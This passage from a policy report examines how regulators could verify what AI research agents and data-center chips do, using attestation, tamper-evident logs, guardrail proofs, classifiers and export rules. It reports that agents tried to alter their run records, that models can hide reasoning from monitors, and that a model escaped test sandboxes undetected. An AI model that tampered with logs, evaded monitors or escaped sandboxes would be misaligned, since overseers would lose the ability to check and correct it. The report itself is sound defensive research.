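However, the restriction has to be tight. Adding a general Python tool would bring back the interpreter problem, because the agent could write any experiment. Even under the narrow version, the agent could discover something like FlashAttention that also makes training cheaper. It could also include untested ideas about training in any summary it writes for the engineers.

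### What Rice's theorem adds

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of analyzing programs, means that a reviewer of agent-written code will sometimes have to answer "don't know" or risk being wrong. But it may not be the underlying reason that identifying an agent's code does not identify its research.

But the theorem doesn't stop the regulator from rejecting scripts it can't understand, just as it can reject the operator's own code. The theorem also doesn't rule out finding out what happened in a completed run, because the run took a finite number of steps and the regulator could replay them if it had a full record.

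Condition E instead fails because the regulator needs to know which inputs the agent received, and no analysis of the measured code can supply them. Similarly, programmers know exactly how the Python interpreter treats any script, but they can't learn from the interpreter's code which script it ran. Even if the regulator had a magic device that could answer every question about program behavior, and asked whether the May agent does forbidden research, the correct answer would be "with some inputs, yes".

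The theorem covers only what a program computes, but a rule about research may also depend on why someone ran the program. The fine-tuning in step 2 would be the same computation whether the agent ran it to repair model B or to try out a training method.

### How little computing a new idea may need

If the regulator can't tell one kind of research from another by its code, it might hope to notice forbidden research by how much computing it uses. The best available evidence on this is Barnett (2025). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* identifies 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and estimates the computing used for the experiments in the original papers.

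About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, or roughly 10²¹. Some of Barnett's examples needed far less:

| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into units | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
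| Transformer | Provides the basic design of most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a workable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's training among many GPUs | Negligible | 50 |

At the rate assumed throughout, one H100 could repeat the transformer paper's experiments in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Such innovations often make the same calculation more efficient, so researchers can test them without a long training run, though they may need many GPUs for a short time.

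This makes such research hard to detect. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Inside the operator's declared cluster, an eight-GPU server would reach 10²¹ operations in about three and a half days, using about 700 GPU-hours. If the accounting allowed a 1% error, the unaccounted GPU-hours would be enough for about 100 such projects a month. The May agent had 5,760 GPU-hours, enough for eight such projects, and the operator had declared all of those hours.

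Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute the research used, because they leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea still works in larger models. They also exclude closed labs and improvements made after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have found more efficient ways to make the same discoveries.

The requirements are also rising, and among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those with significant operations will need 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run. Work on that scale would be much harder to hide in a secret laboratory. But the operator in the example could still assign 1,000 of its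 10,000 GPUs to a declared research agent, and the size of the job would not reveal its subject.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

There is evidence that small experiments are less useful than Barnett's count suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) separates past progress into individual innovations and examines how their benefits change with the amount of computing. It extrapolates that two innovations, the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both save proportionally more computing in larger training runs. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly in large ones, so researchers need bigger tests to find the good ones.

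These findings are consistent with Barnett's. The transformer's first experiments needed little compute, even though its largest benefits came later, in much bigger models. An agent with eight GPUs might find the next such idea but be unable to tell it from a dozen others that will fail at scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favored large scales. A common model calculates an AI system's capability by multiplying the quality of its algorithms by the amount of computing used to train it, so a sudden improvement in algorithms raises capability by the same factor. The paper adds that if new algorithms help only developers with enough computing to exploit them, a leap in automated research would have much less effect until the chips arrived. But it also offers another explanation for the pattern, that developers may have found methods that suit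 large training runs because they were planning large runs. If so, a group restricted to small clusters might look for methods that work well there, and research agents could make that search much faster.

When a new training method depends on scale, a regulator that misses its discovery has a second chance to catch the forbidden research, because it may see someone use the method in a large run. Scher proposes reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods that could advance frontier AI. Attestation suits this task better than it suits monitoring the agent, because a large training run can have fixed code that an auditor reads before the run starts. The auditor would then find the update rule from May when the operator submitted a training program that contained it. The review would miss a method that the operator used only in a secret data center, or one whose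 benefits were already large on eight GPUs.

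## What could be attested around a research agent instead

A measurement of the May agent at launch would not reveal whether it later studied training methods. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that, generally, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what the agent will do. The regulator could instead ask for signed evidence about the agent's surroundings, such as the limits on its tools, a record of its actions and the experiments it launched.

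This evidence will be weakest when the prover is a government. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are in use. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Limits that the harness enforces

The harness is the easiest part to attest because it is ordinary software that exists before the run. The regulator could approve a harness that gives the agent eight GPUs, four tools and no internet connection, and ends the run after 30 days. A certificate with that harness's hash would show that the limits applied, whatever the agent did within them.

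*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a working system of this kind. A *guardrail* is software that checks what goes into and comes out of an agent and blocks whatever breaks a rule. The system lets a developer prove to users that a guardrail was running without showing them the agent:

1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls where needed.
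2. A TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The TEE does not measure the agent.
4. A user sends a message *x*, and the agent produces a response *r*. The wrapper obtains a signed report that contains its own measurement and a hash of *x* and *r*.
5. The user compares the measurement with the hash of the public code, and checks that the second hash matches the exchange.

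The agent stays outside the measurement, so the operator can give it new instructions, or it can rewrite its own notes, without producing an unfamiliar hash. This suits research agents, which change constantly, because the regulator only has to recognize the wrapper.

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Running the guardrail and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE, and each signed report added about a tenth of a second. In 210 trials they altered the guardrail's code, the report or the response, and the user's check caught every change. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one but very little compared with eight H100s. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, so the report could not show which weights had produced the answers, and a regulator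 would also need a certificate for the model.

The researchers warn that proof that a guardrail ran does not prove an agent is safe, and should not be advertised as if it did. Their content guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a test set, and 41% of its alarms were false. The signed report looks the same whether the guardrail catches a message or misses it. A malicious developer can also look for weaknesses in a guardrail whose code is public, and the unmeasured agent might exploit a flaw in the wrapper. To reduce the risk to the wrapper, the researchers suggest that developers load only prompts, with no executable code.

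But a research agent has to run code. The harness could send each script to a separate CVM and treat the output as untrusted data, which would keep the agent's programs away from the software that enforces the limits. Even then, the regulator would not know what the agent did within those limits. Every step of the May project, including the forbidden one, could be done with eight GPUs and no internet connection.

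### Comparing actions with a declared profile

Li and colleagues' system, AEGIS, compares an agent's actions with a profile of permitted ones, and can enforce finer limits than a list of tools. The profile also sets budgets for data, running time and memory, and controls whether agents may pass data to one another. AEGIS ties each profile to a job number in the cluster's scheduler so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one. When an agent breaks a limit, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its file access, pause the job or end it.

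Li and colleagues ran AEGIS on a single AMD server with 256 cores. In each of their four attacks, an outsider used hidden instructions to take over an agent and make it send data out. AEGIS caught all four, in three trials each. On recordings of the same attacks, three simpler defenses caught two each and a fourth caught none. A version of AEGIS that checked only file paths also caught none, so the details of the profile mattered a great deal. The estimated overhead of about 4% for 500 agents comes from a controlled study, not a working cluster.

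These results are good evidence that AEGIS can detect data theft by a hijacked agent. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect an agent drifting from one research topic to another, because a profile can forbid a file or a network address but has no entry for "research on training methods". AEGIS also acts only after an agent has broken a limit.

The bigger obstacle is that Li and colleagues designed AEGIS for a defender who runs the cluster. Its security therefore depends on the operating system, the monitoring program on each machine and the scheduler, all of which the operator would control here. Attestation might partly solve this problem. If the monitoring program and the operating system were part of the CVM's measured image, the operator could not replace them unnoticed, and the regulator could run the central verifier itself. The approved image would also have to lock out the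 operator's administrators. Nobody appears to have tested AEGIS in this form.

### A log that the operator cannot rewrite

The regulator needs a log to find out what the agent did within its limits. The harness could add an entry for every instruction the agent receives, every tool call and its result, and every script the agent writes. Each entry's hash would also cover the previous hash, as in the CPU's run-time registers, so changing entry 40 would alter every later hash. If the harness also sends the latest hash to the regulator every hour, the operator cannot later remove the end of the log or rewrite a whole day undetected.

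The log must be protected from tampering by the agent as well as the operator. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their runs, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Existing systems differ in how much they record. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) logs the agent's identity, its model, the time, the tool and a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. The hash lets an auditor check the log without seeing sensitive material. But a regulator that has only the hash of a script cannot tell whether the script trains a model, so the operator would have to keep the scripts and hand over any that the regulator selects. The log does not yet cover the model's reasoning or output.

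*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals the record of a whole run with a signature and a trusted timestamp, and enters it in an append-only log. In its tests, it detected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected model call. But on average it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for, because it does not yet record some types of event. It can also replay a run using stored model responses instead of calling the model again. Replaying the model calls worked in all ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the replay could not yet substitute the tools' stored results.

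Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would reveal. In a workload declaration, the operator would hold that key. It would be better for the harness to create the key inside its CVM and put the public half in the CVM's attestation report. A valid signature would then show that the approved harness wrote the entry, provided nobody had broken into the TEE. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still lists this link between log entries and attested hardware as a gap. Intel's and AMD's processors provide the basis for it, but adapting them to language-model agents is difficult because these agents need a lot of memory, behave partly at random and stream their output.

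A complete log would prove what passed through the harness, but it would not include a conversation between two engineers about the agent's results, or anything the model worked out without writing it down.

### Two hundred experiments in one day

A month-long log gives the regulator one very large record. Requiring a separate declaration and certificate for every job would split it into pieces that a computer can check as they arrive.

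Suppose that on May 14 the agent launches 200 experiments on its eight H100s. The server provides 192 GPU-hours a day, so each experiment gets one GPU for just under an hour, enough for about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The harness starts each job only after the agent has declared the job's purpose, program, starting model, data and maximum running time. Afterwards it issues a certificate with the fields described earlier for the March run, plus the hash of the declaration and the time the job took.

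By midnight, the regulator has 200 declarations and 200 certificates. Suppose 150 of the jobs used programs that an auditor has approved for compressing, fine-tuning or testing a model, and the other 50 ran scripts the agent wrote that day.

| What the regulator receives | What it can conclude | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 150 familiar program hashes | Which approved operation each job performed | Why the agent chose those settings |
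| 50 unfamiliar program hashes | The operator cannot swap these scripts for others later | What the scripts do, until someone reads them |
| Hashes of the starting models | 170 jobs began with model B or a version of it, and 30 began with random weights | Whether the 30 had anything to do with cheaper inference |
| Running times | The jobs account for 188 of the 192 GPU-hours | Whether the agent needed all that time |
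| Hashes of the results | Which results later jobs used | What the agent learned from them |

The 30 jobs that began with random weights are the forbidden fourth step of the May project, in which the agent trained small models from scratch. The regulator would not have noticed them from a single certificate covering the whole month. If each job has its own certificate, the regulator can see such jobs the same day, or approve only a harness that blocks them.

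The third step is harder to catch. Suppose 40 of the approved fine-tuning jobs used different update rules. Each job on its own is a permitted repair of model B, and the regulator can see that the agent was studying update rules only by comparing all 40. For that comparison it needs the settings files themselves, because their hashes would not reveal the pattern.

The declared purposes do not settle the matter either, since the agent writes them, but they have some value. Scher suggests that organizations should register research plans in advance, mainly to prevent accidental violations. Registration also makes violations harder to excuse, because a later violation means that either the authorities misjudged the plan or someone bypassed the process. Human researchers would find 200 registrations a day intolerable, but an agent can write them in seconds.

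The certificates would also take little GPU time. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 28 extra seconds to certify one prompt to a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, 200 certificates would take about an hour and a half, less than 1% of the day's GPU time.

If the agent passes work to other agents, the harness also has to track who authorized what. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each agent in a chain should receive narrower permissions than the one before it, and that no widely used standard exists for verifying a long chain. A single harness could simply check that the running times the agent allots to its 200 jobs total no more than 192 GPU-hours, and that no job is permitted to use data that the agent itself may not use.

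A regulator might prefer a single statement to 200 certificates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security processors that collect detailed receipts from AI chips and combine them into more general claims. For May 14, the combined receipt might state that all the jobs used approved data and that 30 of them trained a model from scratch. This works only if a program can derive the general claim from the details. In the future, an AI agent might do the analysis for the verifier and report only its conclusion, which would protect the operator's secrets. The proposal leaves some problems open, such as how to tell whether inputs presented as training data contain the results of undeclared computing.

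Between experiments, the agent reads results, decides what to try next and updates its notes. If its model writes 1,000 tokens per second, it produces 86 million tokens a day, and the 200 declarations are a tiny part of them. Certificates could include a hash of the notes, but the regulator would learn only that the notes changed after, for example, the 63rd job. Someone would have to read the notes to find out that they now contain a ranking of update rules.

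### Recording each new version of the agent

Certificates can also keep track of an agent that changes itself. Baker and colleagues want workload certificates to confirm the histories of models, and the same method could cover the rest of the agent. Each version would get an identifier that includes its predecessor's:

*V*ᵢ = *H*(*V*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ harness ‖ weights ‖ instructions ‖ notes ‖ tests).

The words stand for the hashes of those files. "Harness" here means the parts that the agent may edit. A fixed outer program, which the agent cannot change, must calculate the identifiers and sign the certificates.

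Suppose version 4 of the agent rewrites its tool for launching jobs on June 2. The outer program hashes the new files, runs the agent's practice tasks, and issues a certificate for version 5 that names version 4 as its parent. From then on, every job certificate names version 5. On June 20, an auditor discovers that the new tool sometimes labels training jobs as tests. The regulator can then find every job that version 5 launched and every later version that inherited the tool.

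If the system keeps an archive of old versions and can build on any of them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, the certificates form a tree. Searching a very large tree should still be fast. Seyedkazemi Ardebili stored 10 million links between records, and 99% of searches for everything within five links of a given record finished within 45.5 milliseconds.

The hash of the practice tasks could be especially useful. Roesner and Kohno made self-modifying agents write insecure code by altering the tasks the agents practiced on. A regulator with a list of approved tasks would have seen an unfamiliar hash before the first bad version appeared, though it would not have known what the change would do.

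The harness could also refuse to run any version without a certificate. Nguyen and Husain tested a similar check in a simulation, comparing an agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved list before the agent handled a request. The check stopped every attempt to swap the model or edit the agent's instructions. Every model swap succeeded without it. The check did not defend against harmful instructions in the data an agent reads. It also relied on accurate reports from the machine running the agent, so an untrusted operator would have to run the check inside a TEE.

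A version history shows which files changed and when, but not how the changes affect what research the agent chooses to do. It can also miss monkey patching, which changes the agent's code in memory while it runs but leaves the files unchanged. If the agent produces 40 versions a day, nobody will retest each one thoroughly. The regulator could reasonably let new versions run under strict limits and require a full test before any of them gets more GPUs or new tools.

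### Checking the content of the work

None of the evidence so far identifies the subject of the research. Scher lists five mechanisms for declared chips, from the most promising to the least, and several of them try to do so:

| Mechanism | What inspectors would do | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing training code | Check training runs on monitored clusters for new methods | Misses methods that a secret data center both develops and uses |
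| Monitoring inference | Run classifiers on all prompts, tool use and outputs | Users or models may disguise the work, and proving to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything is hard |
| Reviewing training data | Look for prohibited improvements to the data | Ways to prove which data a model learned from need more research, and "improvement" is hard to define |
| Classifying chip activity | Use signs such as power draw and memory traffic to spot experiments | Most realistic definitions of restricted research do not correspond to such simple signs |
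| Allowing only approved models | Make chips refuse models that could do restricted research | Nobody can easily rule out that a model has the ability, and proprietary systems make it hard for chips to prove which model they run |

All five apply only to chips that inspectors already monitor. This limitation matters most for inference, which needs so few chips that Scher would want nearly every relevant cluster covered.

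Classifiers are the most direct way to check a research agent. Many AI companies already use them to detect prohibited uses of their models. Scher expects that adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but that convincing outside inspectors that everything goes through the classifier would be much harder. Attestation could help convince them. If the approved harness contains the classifier and sends it every prompt, script and result, the harness's hash shows that nothing passed through it unchecked. The operator could still run the same model elsewhere without the harness, so the regulator would also need a complete account of the chips.

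Attestation would also let the classifier stay secret. Proof-of-guardrail requires a public guardrail, which a dishonest developer can study. A regulator could instead load an encrypted classifier into the TEE and let the operator see only its hash and verdicts, as with the secret code reviewer discussed earlier.

The number of false alarms may decide whether a classifier is practical. Suppose that 100 agents each launch 200 jobs a day, and that 20 of these 20,000 jobs are restricted research. A classifier that catches 90% of the restricted jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 218 alarms a day, 18 of them real. A small team could review that many. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would raise about 2,000 alarms a day for the same 18 restricted jobs.

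Scher also proposes that an AI review all code at organizations likely to do restricted research and report only relevant findings, such as the fact that a script contains a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to confirm that the review takes place every time, and that the reviewer is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection. A signed certificate from the harness could establish that the review takes place every time, but not that the reviewer meets the other conditions.

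### Chips that run only approved models

No one would need to read everything the agent writes if the chips ran only models from an approved list and every model on that list was too weak for restricted research. Before a chip loads a model, approved system software hashes the weights and compares the result with the list. The certificate then proves that no other weights ran.

Such a list conflicts with the agent's own experiments. Most of the 200 jobs on May 14 compress or train a model, so they produce weights that are not on the list. The operator could divide the chips into two groups, one to run the agent's own approved model and another to run the experiments under per-job certificates. Approval of a model should not extend to its fine-tuned versions. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, although controls outside the model can survive.

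To get suitable models for the list, an agreement could restrict how developers train them. Scher gives the example of a 5% cap on code in the training data, combined with a maximum score on tests of AI research skill. PAL\*M can produce a certificate with statistics about the dataset, which might verify compliance with the cap. A low test score is weaker evidence because a model may be capable of more than it shows on the test. Scher also notes that the closest precedent, digital rights management for films and software, has a poor record.

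Baker and colleagues consider a more ambitious version, in which tamper-proof chips refuse any work that breaks the rules. The chips could require a license that depends on their workload certificates, or check each job automatically. Because the rule would be built into the chip, it would apply even in a data center that the regulator had never found. Baker and colleagues see major technical problems and serious tradeoffs in this approach. The chip would also still need a test to distinguish permitted jobs from forbidden ones, and this approach does not make restricted research any easier to define.

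### Who judges the research, and from what

The main objection to these measures is that a person or an AI must still judge the content. Attestation can show that a log is authentic and that a particular classifier processed it, but not that the classifier was right to treat the 40 fine-tuning jobs as a repair of model B. Careful human reviewers might also disagree about those jobs, because the rule does not define exactly where work on inference ends and work on training begins.

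The agent's written reasoning might explain why it ran those 40 jobs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing how far overseers can rely on such text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

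ifeng gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model that AISI had tested before could manage only problems worth about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when someone tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

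The developers' statements agree with AISI's findings. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI on "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, but considers the model's reasoning still legible and informative.

A monitor that reads only an agent's actions can also miss misbehavior. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.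 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Misbehavior seems hard to hide in research that depends on hundreds of experiments, because the agent cannot compare 40 update rules without running 40 jobs. The regulator should therefore rely more on scripts, settings and results than on the agent's stated reasons. This does not help with research that an agent can do by thinking alone, where the written reasoning may be the only evidence.

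## Who could rely on attested declarations, and for what

The same signed report might reasonably satisfy a hospital that rents eight GPUs but not a government that suspects a rival of secret training. The hardware's owner has much more to gain from deceiving the government, and the government also needs to know about far more chips.

### Four users of the same report

| User | What the prover declares | Who controls the hardware | What cheating would gain | Weakest condition |
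|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checking a provider | A named model answers the customer's requests in private | The provider | Lower costs, or the customer's data | B: the report is genuine |
| Domestic regulator checking a company | What the company's chips did over a month or a year | The company or its cloud provider | A lead over competitors, or escape from safety duties | E: the code tells you the activity |
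| Exporting state checking a foreign data center | Where the chips are, who uses them and for what | A company under another government | Income from barred customers | D: nothing is missing |
| Rival states checking each other | All large clusters comply with a treaty | A state, or companies it can direct | A military or economic advantage | B, closely followed by D |

Most customers could rely on a certificate to check that a provider is serving the model it claims to serve. Suppose a provider says it serves Qwen 3.5 at one byte per parameter, which takes at least five H100s. At half a byte per parameter, three would be enough, and the customer might not notice the difference in the answers. A certificate with the hash of the weights would expose the substitution. If the serving program is public, the customer can also check what it does. The customer doesn't need to know about the provider's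 other chips, and it already knows the purpose of its own requests. The provider could still forge the certificate, but it would have to extract signing keys from its own servers to save two GPUs per copy of the model, and it could lose its customers if anyone found out.

A domestic regulator has to know about all the company's chips, but it has legal powers that a customer lacks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which the operator's 10,000 GPUs could perform in about 29 days. A regulator could check for such a run by demanding billing records, inspecting the servers and questioning staff. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for commercial reasons, although these records don't cover chips in a developer's own building. Legal powers help with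 forged reports and missing declarations, but they help less when the company's chips run research agents, because even if a court orders the company to hand over an agent's log, someone still has to judge the research.

An exporting state may have little access to the building that houses the chips. A GPU report contains no location, so a smuggled chip could keep answering challenges from another country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they shipped servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. The paper suggests confirming serial numbers with a signed response from a powered-on chip. A replica could not produce one, so even a GPU report with no information about the workload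 would have helped in that inspection.

Between rival states, the gain from cheating could justify almost any effort to forge reports, and the prover may control the chip designer as well as the building. Inspectors may also be unable to reach some chips. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to let others track AI chips in military data centers. Condition B is weakest at the declared sites, and condition D is weakest everywhere else.

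### What governments and companies have tried

Baker and colleagues mention the UK AI Security Institute's pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. The developer and the tester in such an evaluation have both agreed to take part, and each mainly wants to protect its own secrets, which is much closer to the customer's situation than to a treaty inspection. A successful pilot would not show that attestation works against an owner who attacks the server, or that the developer has declared every other use of its chips.

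Baker and colleagues say the field needs more pilot programs, and they suggest voluntary commitments by companies and collaborations with AI security institutes. In August 2026, Barnett still described chip monitoring as early work that had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations. No public pilot appears to have attested a declaration for a whole cluster.

Checking a chip's location is further along. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that returns within 4 milliseconds means the signer is at most 600 km away. According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and NVIDIA is working on one that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million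 to $12.5 million a year.

An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, or make it seem to be somewhere else by using very fast private connections or taking over a timing server. Checking location by timing replies therefore works best with a dense network of servers and a registry of where each chip should be. This check uses the same root of trust as workload attestation, but it doesn't show which program the chip is running.

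The technology company G42 is developing an assurance framework to show how customers use exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald think their proposed checks could support it.

### What American rules ask for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, is the US rule most relevant to declarations by foreign data centers. The Bureau, which administers American export controls, had long treated remote computing differently from shipping a chip, so a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip without a license could still rent one in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014.

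The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

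"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate assumed throughout, a cluster just below that size would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. A customer below the threshold can therefore still do a lot of training, though the rule was not written to enforce that treaty.

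The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as one. A company could rent 700 GPUs at each of ten sites under different names and use them for one training run. Ownership checks might miss the connection, but workload certificates could expose it if the same model hash kept appearing at all ten sites.

The Bureau's summary of the rule requires suppliers and data centers to investigate their customers' ownership, but contains no requirement for workload attestation. Other American measures also concentrate on location or identity:

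| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule | In force since November 19, 2026 | Licenses and checks on customers' ownership |
| Rule on H200-class chips for China | Published January 15, 2026 | Customer checks and a list of certain remote users |
| Chip Security Act | Passed a House committee in March 2026 | Location verification on exported chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Authority for the Bureau to regulate remote access |

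The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the exporter must describe how the recipient will prevent unauthorized remote access and list any intended remote users in certain countries, including China. The exporter must also confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military or weapons-related uses, a requirement about the workload that it meets with a statement.

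The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the Bureau's authority over rented computing. The House vote on it was 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's summary. As Avellar and Grunewald describe them, neither bill calls for workload attestation.

Attestation would be well suited to one provision of the November rule, the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, more than twice the threshold. Whether the exemption applies depends on what those GPUs do, because an online retailer can also train language models. A certificate could show that the GPUs ran an approved recommender program. An auditor would still have to decide what counts as a recommender, since some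 use the same transformer design as language models. Commenters can propose certificates as evidence for the exemption until the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

Avellar and Grunewald looked for export checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Six of their ten checks concern where the chips are, two concern who the customer is, and two concern what the chips are used for. To check use, an auditor could compare the customer's declared purpose with its known business, or add up the computing that a cloud company has supplied to each customer. They rate the first method's effectiveness as low and the second's as medium. Neither method identifies the program the chips are running. Their choice of methods reflects the Bureau's small budget and old technology, and it seems sensible for a one-year plan. However, they wrote before the November rule, when American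 export controls did not directly cover cloud access, and the recommender exemption now gives the Bureau a stronger reason to ask what the chips run.

### How close attestation is to being ready

Ansari rates mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Ansari rates ordinary remote attestation with today's commercial TEEs as near-term. Workload attestation good enough for regulation is in the "requires research and development" category, which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari still considers it a strong fit for domestic regulation and voluntary use by companies, but suitable for treaties only with caveats.

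Ansari's rating needs an update for a single server, where "near-term" would be fairer. Ansari's main technical reason was that confidential mode could not cover several GPUs, but it now can, and PAL\*M and Attestable Audits are working prototypes, at least for small jobs. The rating still seems right for the operator's 1,250 servers, because nobody has demonstrated a certificate for training across them, and servers now in use cannot be relied on to resist attacks by their owner.

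Ansari does not ask for hardware that nobody can break. The argument distinguishes three kinds of attacker:

- Companies would mostly attack firmware and software, and existing methods such as secure boot can deal with much of this.
- Well-funded groups could extract secrets from some chips by measuring their power use or disturbing their voltage.
- States could open chips and edit their circuits, but could not realistically do this to thousands of chips one at a time. They would be more likely to corrupt the supply chain.

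Ansari concludes that an attack should cost a company or group more than complying would, and that an attack by a state should leave evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

This is a reasonable standard, but TEE.fail weakens the assumption that physical attacks do not scale, because the attack is cheap and copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. Evidence of tampering would have to come from seals and cameras installed before the attack.

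Ansari also gives a deadline for requiring new features in AI chips. Governments can require them because so few companies make the chips, but this leverage may fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. Ansari estimates that work on new on-chip mechanisms would finish in 2032 at the earliest if it started in 2026. This timetable applies more to new circuits, such as tamper-resistant operation counters, than to workload certificates. Developers can build certificates now on GPUs that already have a confidential mode, and improve them as stronger CPUs arrive.

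Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that a treaty would not depend on one technology. The layers are on-chip features, network taps, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, while taps and sensors would be easier to add to existing machines. The layers that depend on people need the least new technology.

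If three layers each missed 30% of violations and their failures were independent, all three would miss the same violation less than 3% of the time. But real layers can interfere with one another. For instance, confidential mode may encrypt the traffic that a network tap has to read. AI research agents could also weaken the layers that depend on people, since a secret project with fewer human researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers.

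Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies more on monitored facilities, where it would move AI chips from all but small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four include on-chip verification, but only Scher and colleagues' would consolidate chips in this way. They consider the approach technically sufficient for chips inside the facilities, even if the monitoring leaves doubts, because inspectors can have a whole facility's power cut off from a single point.

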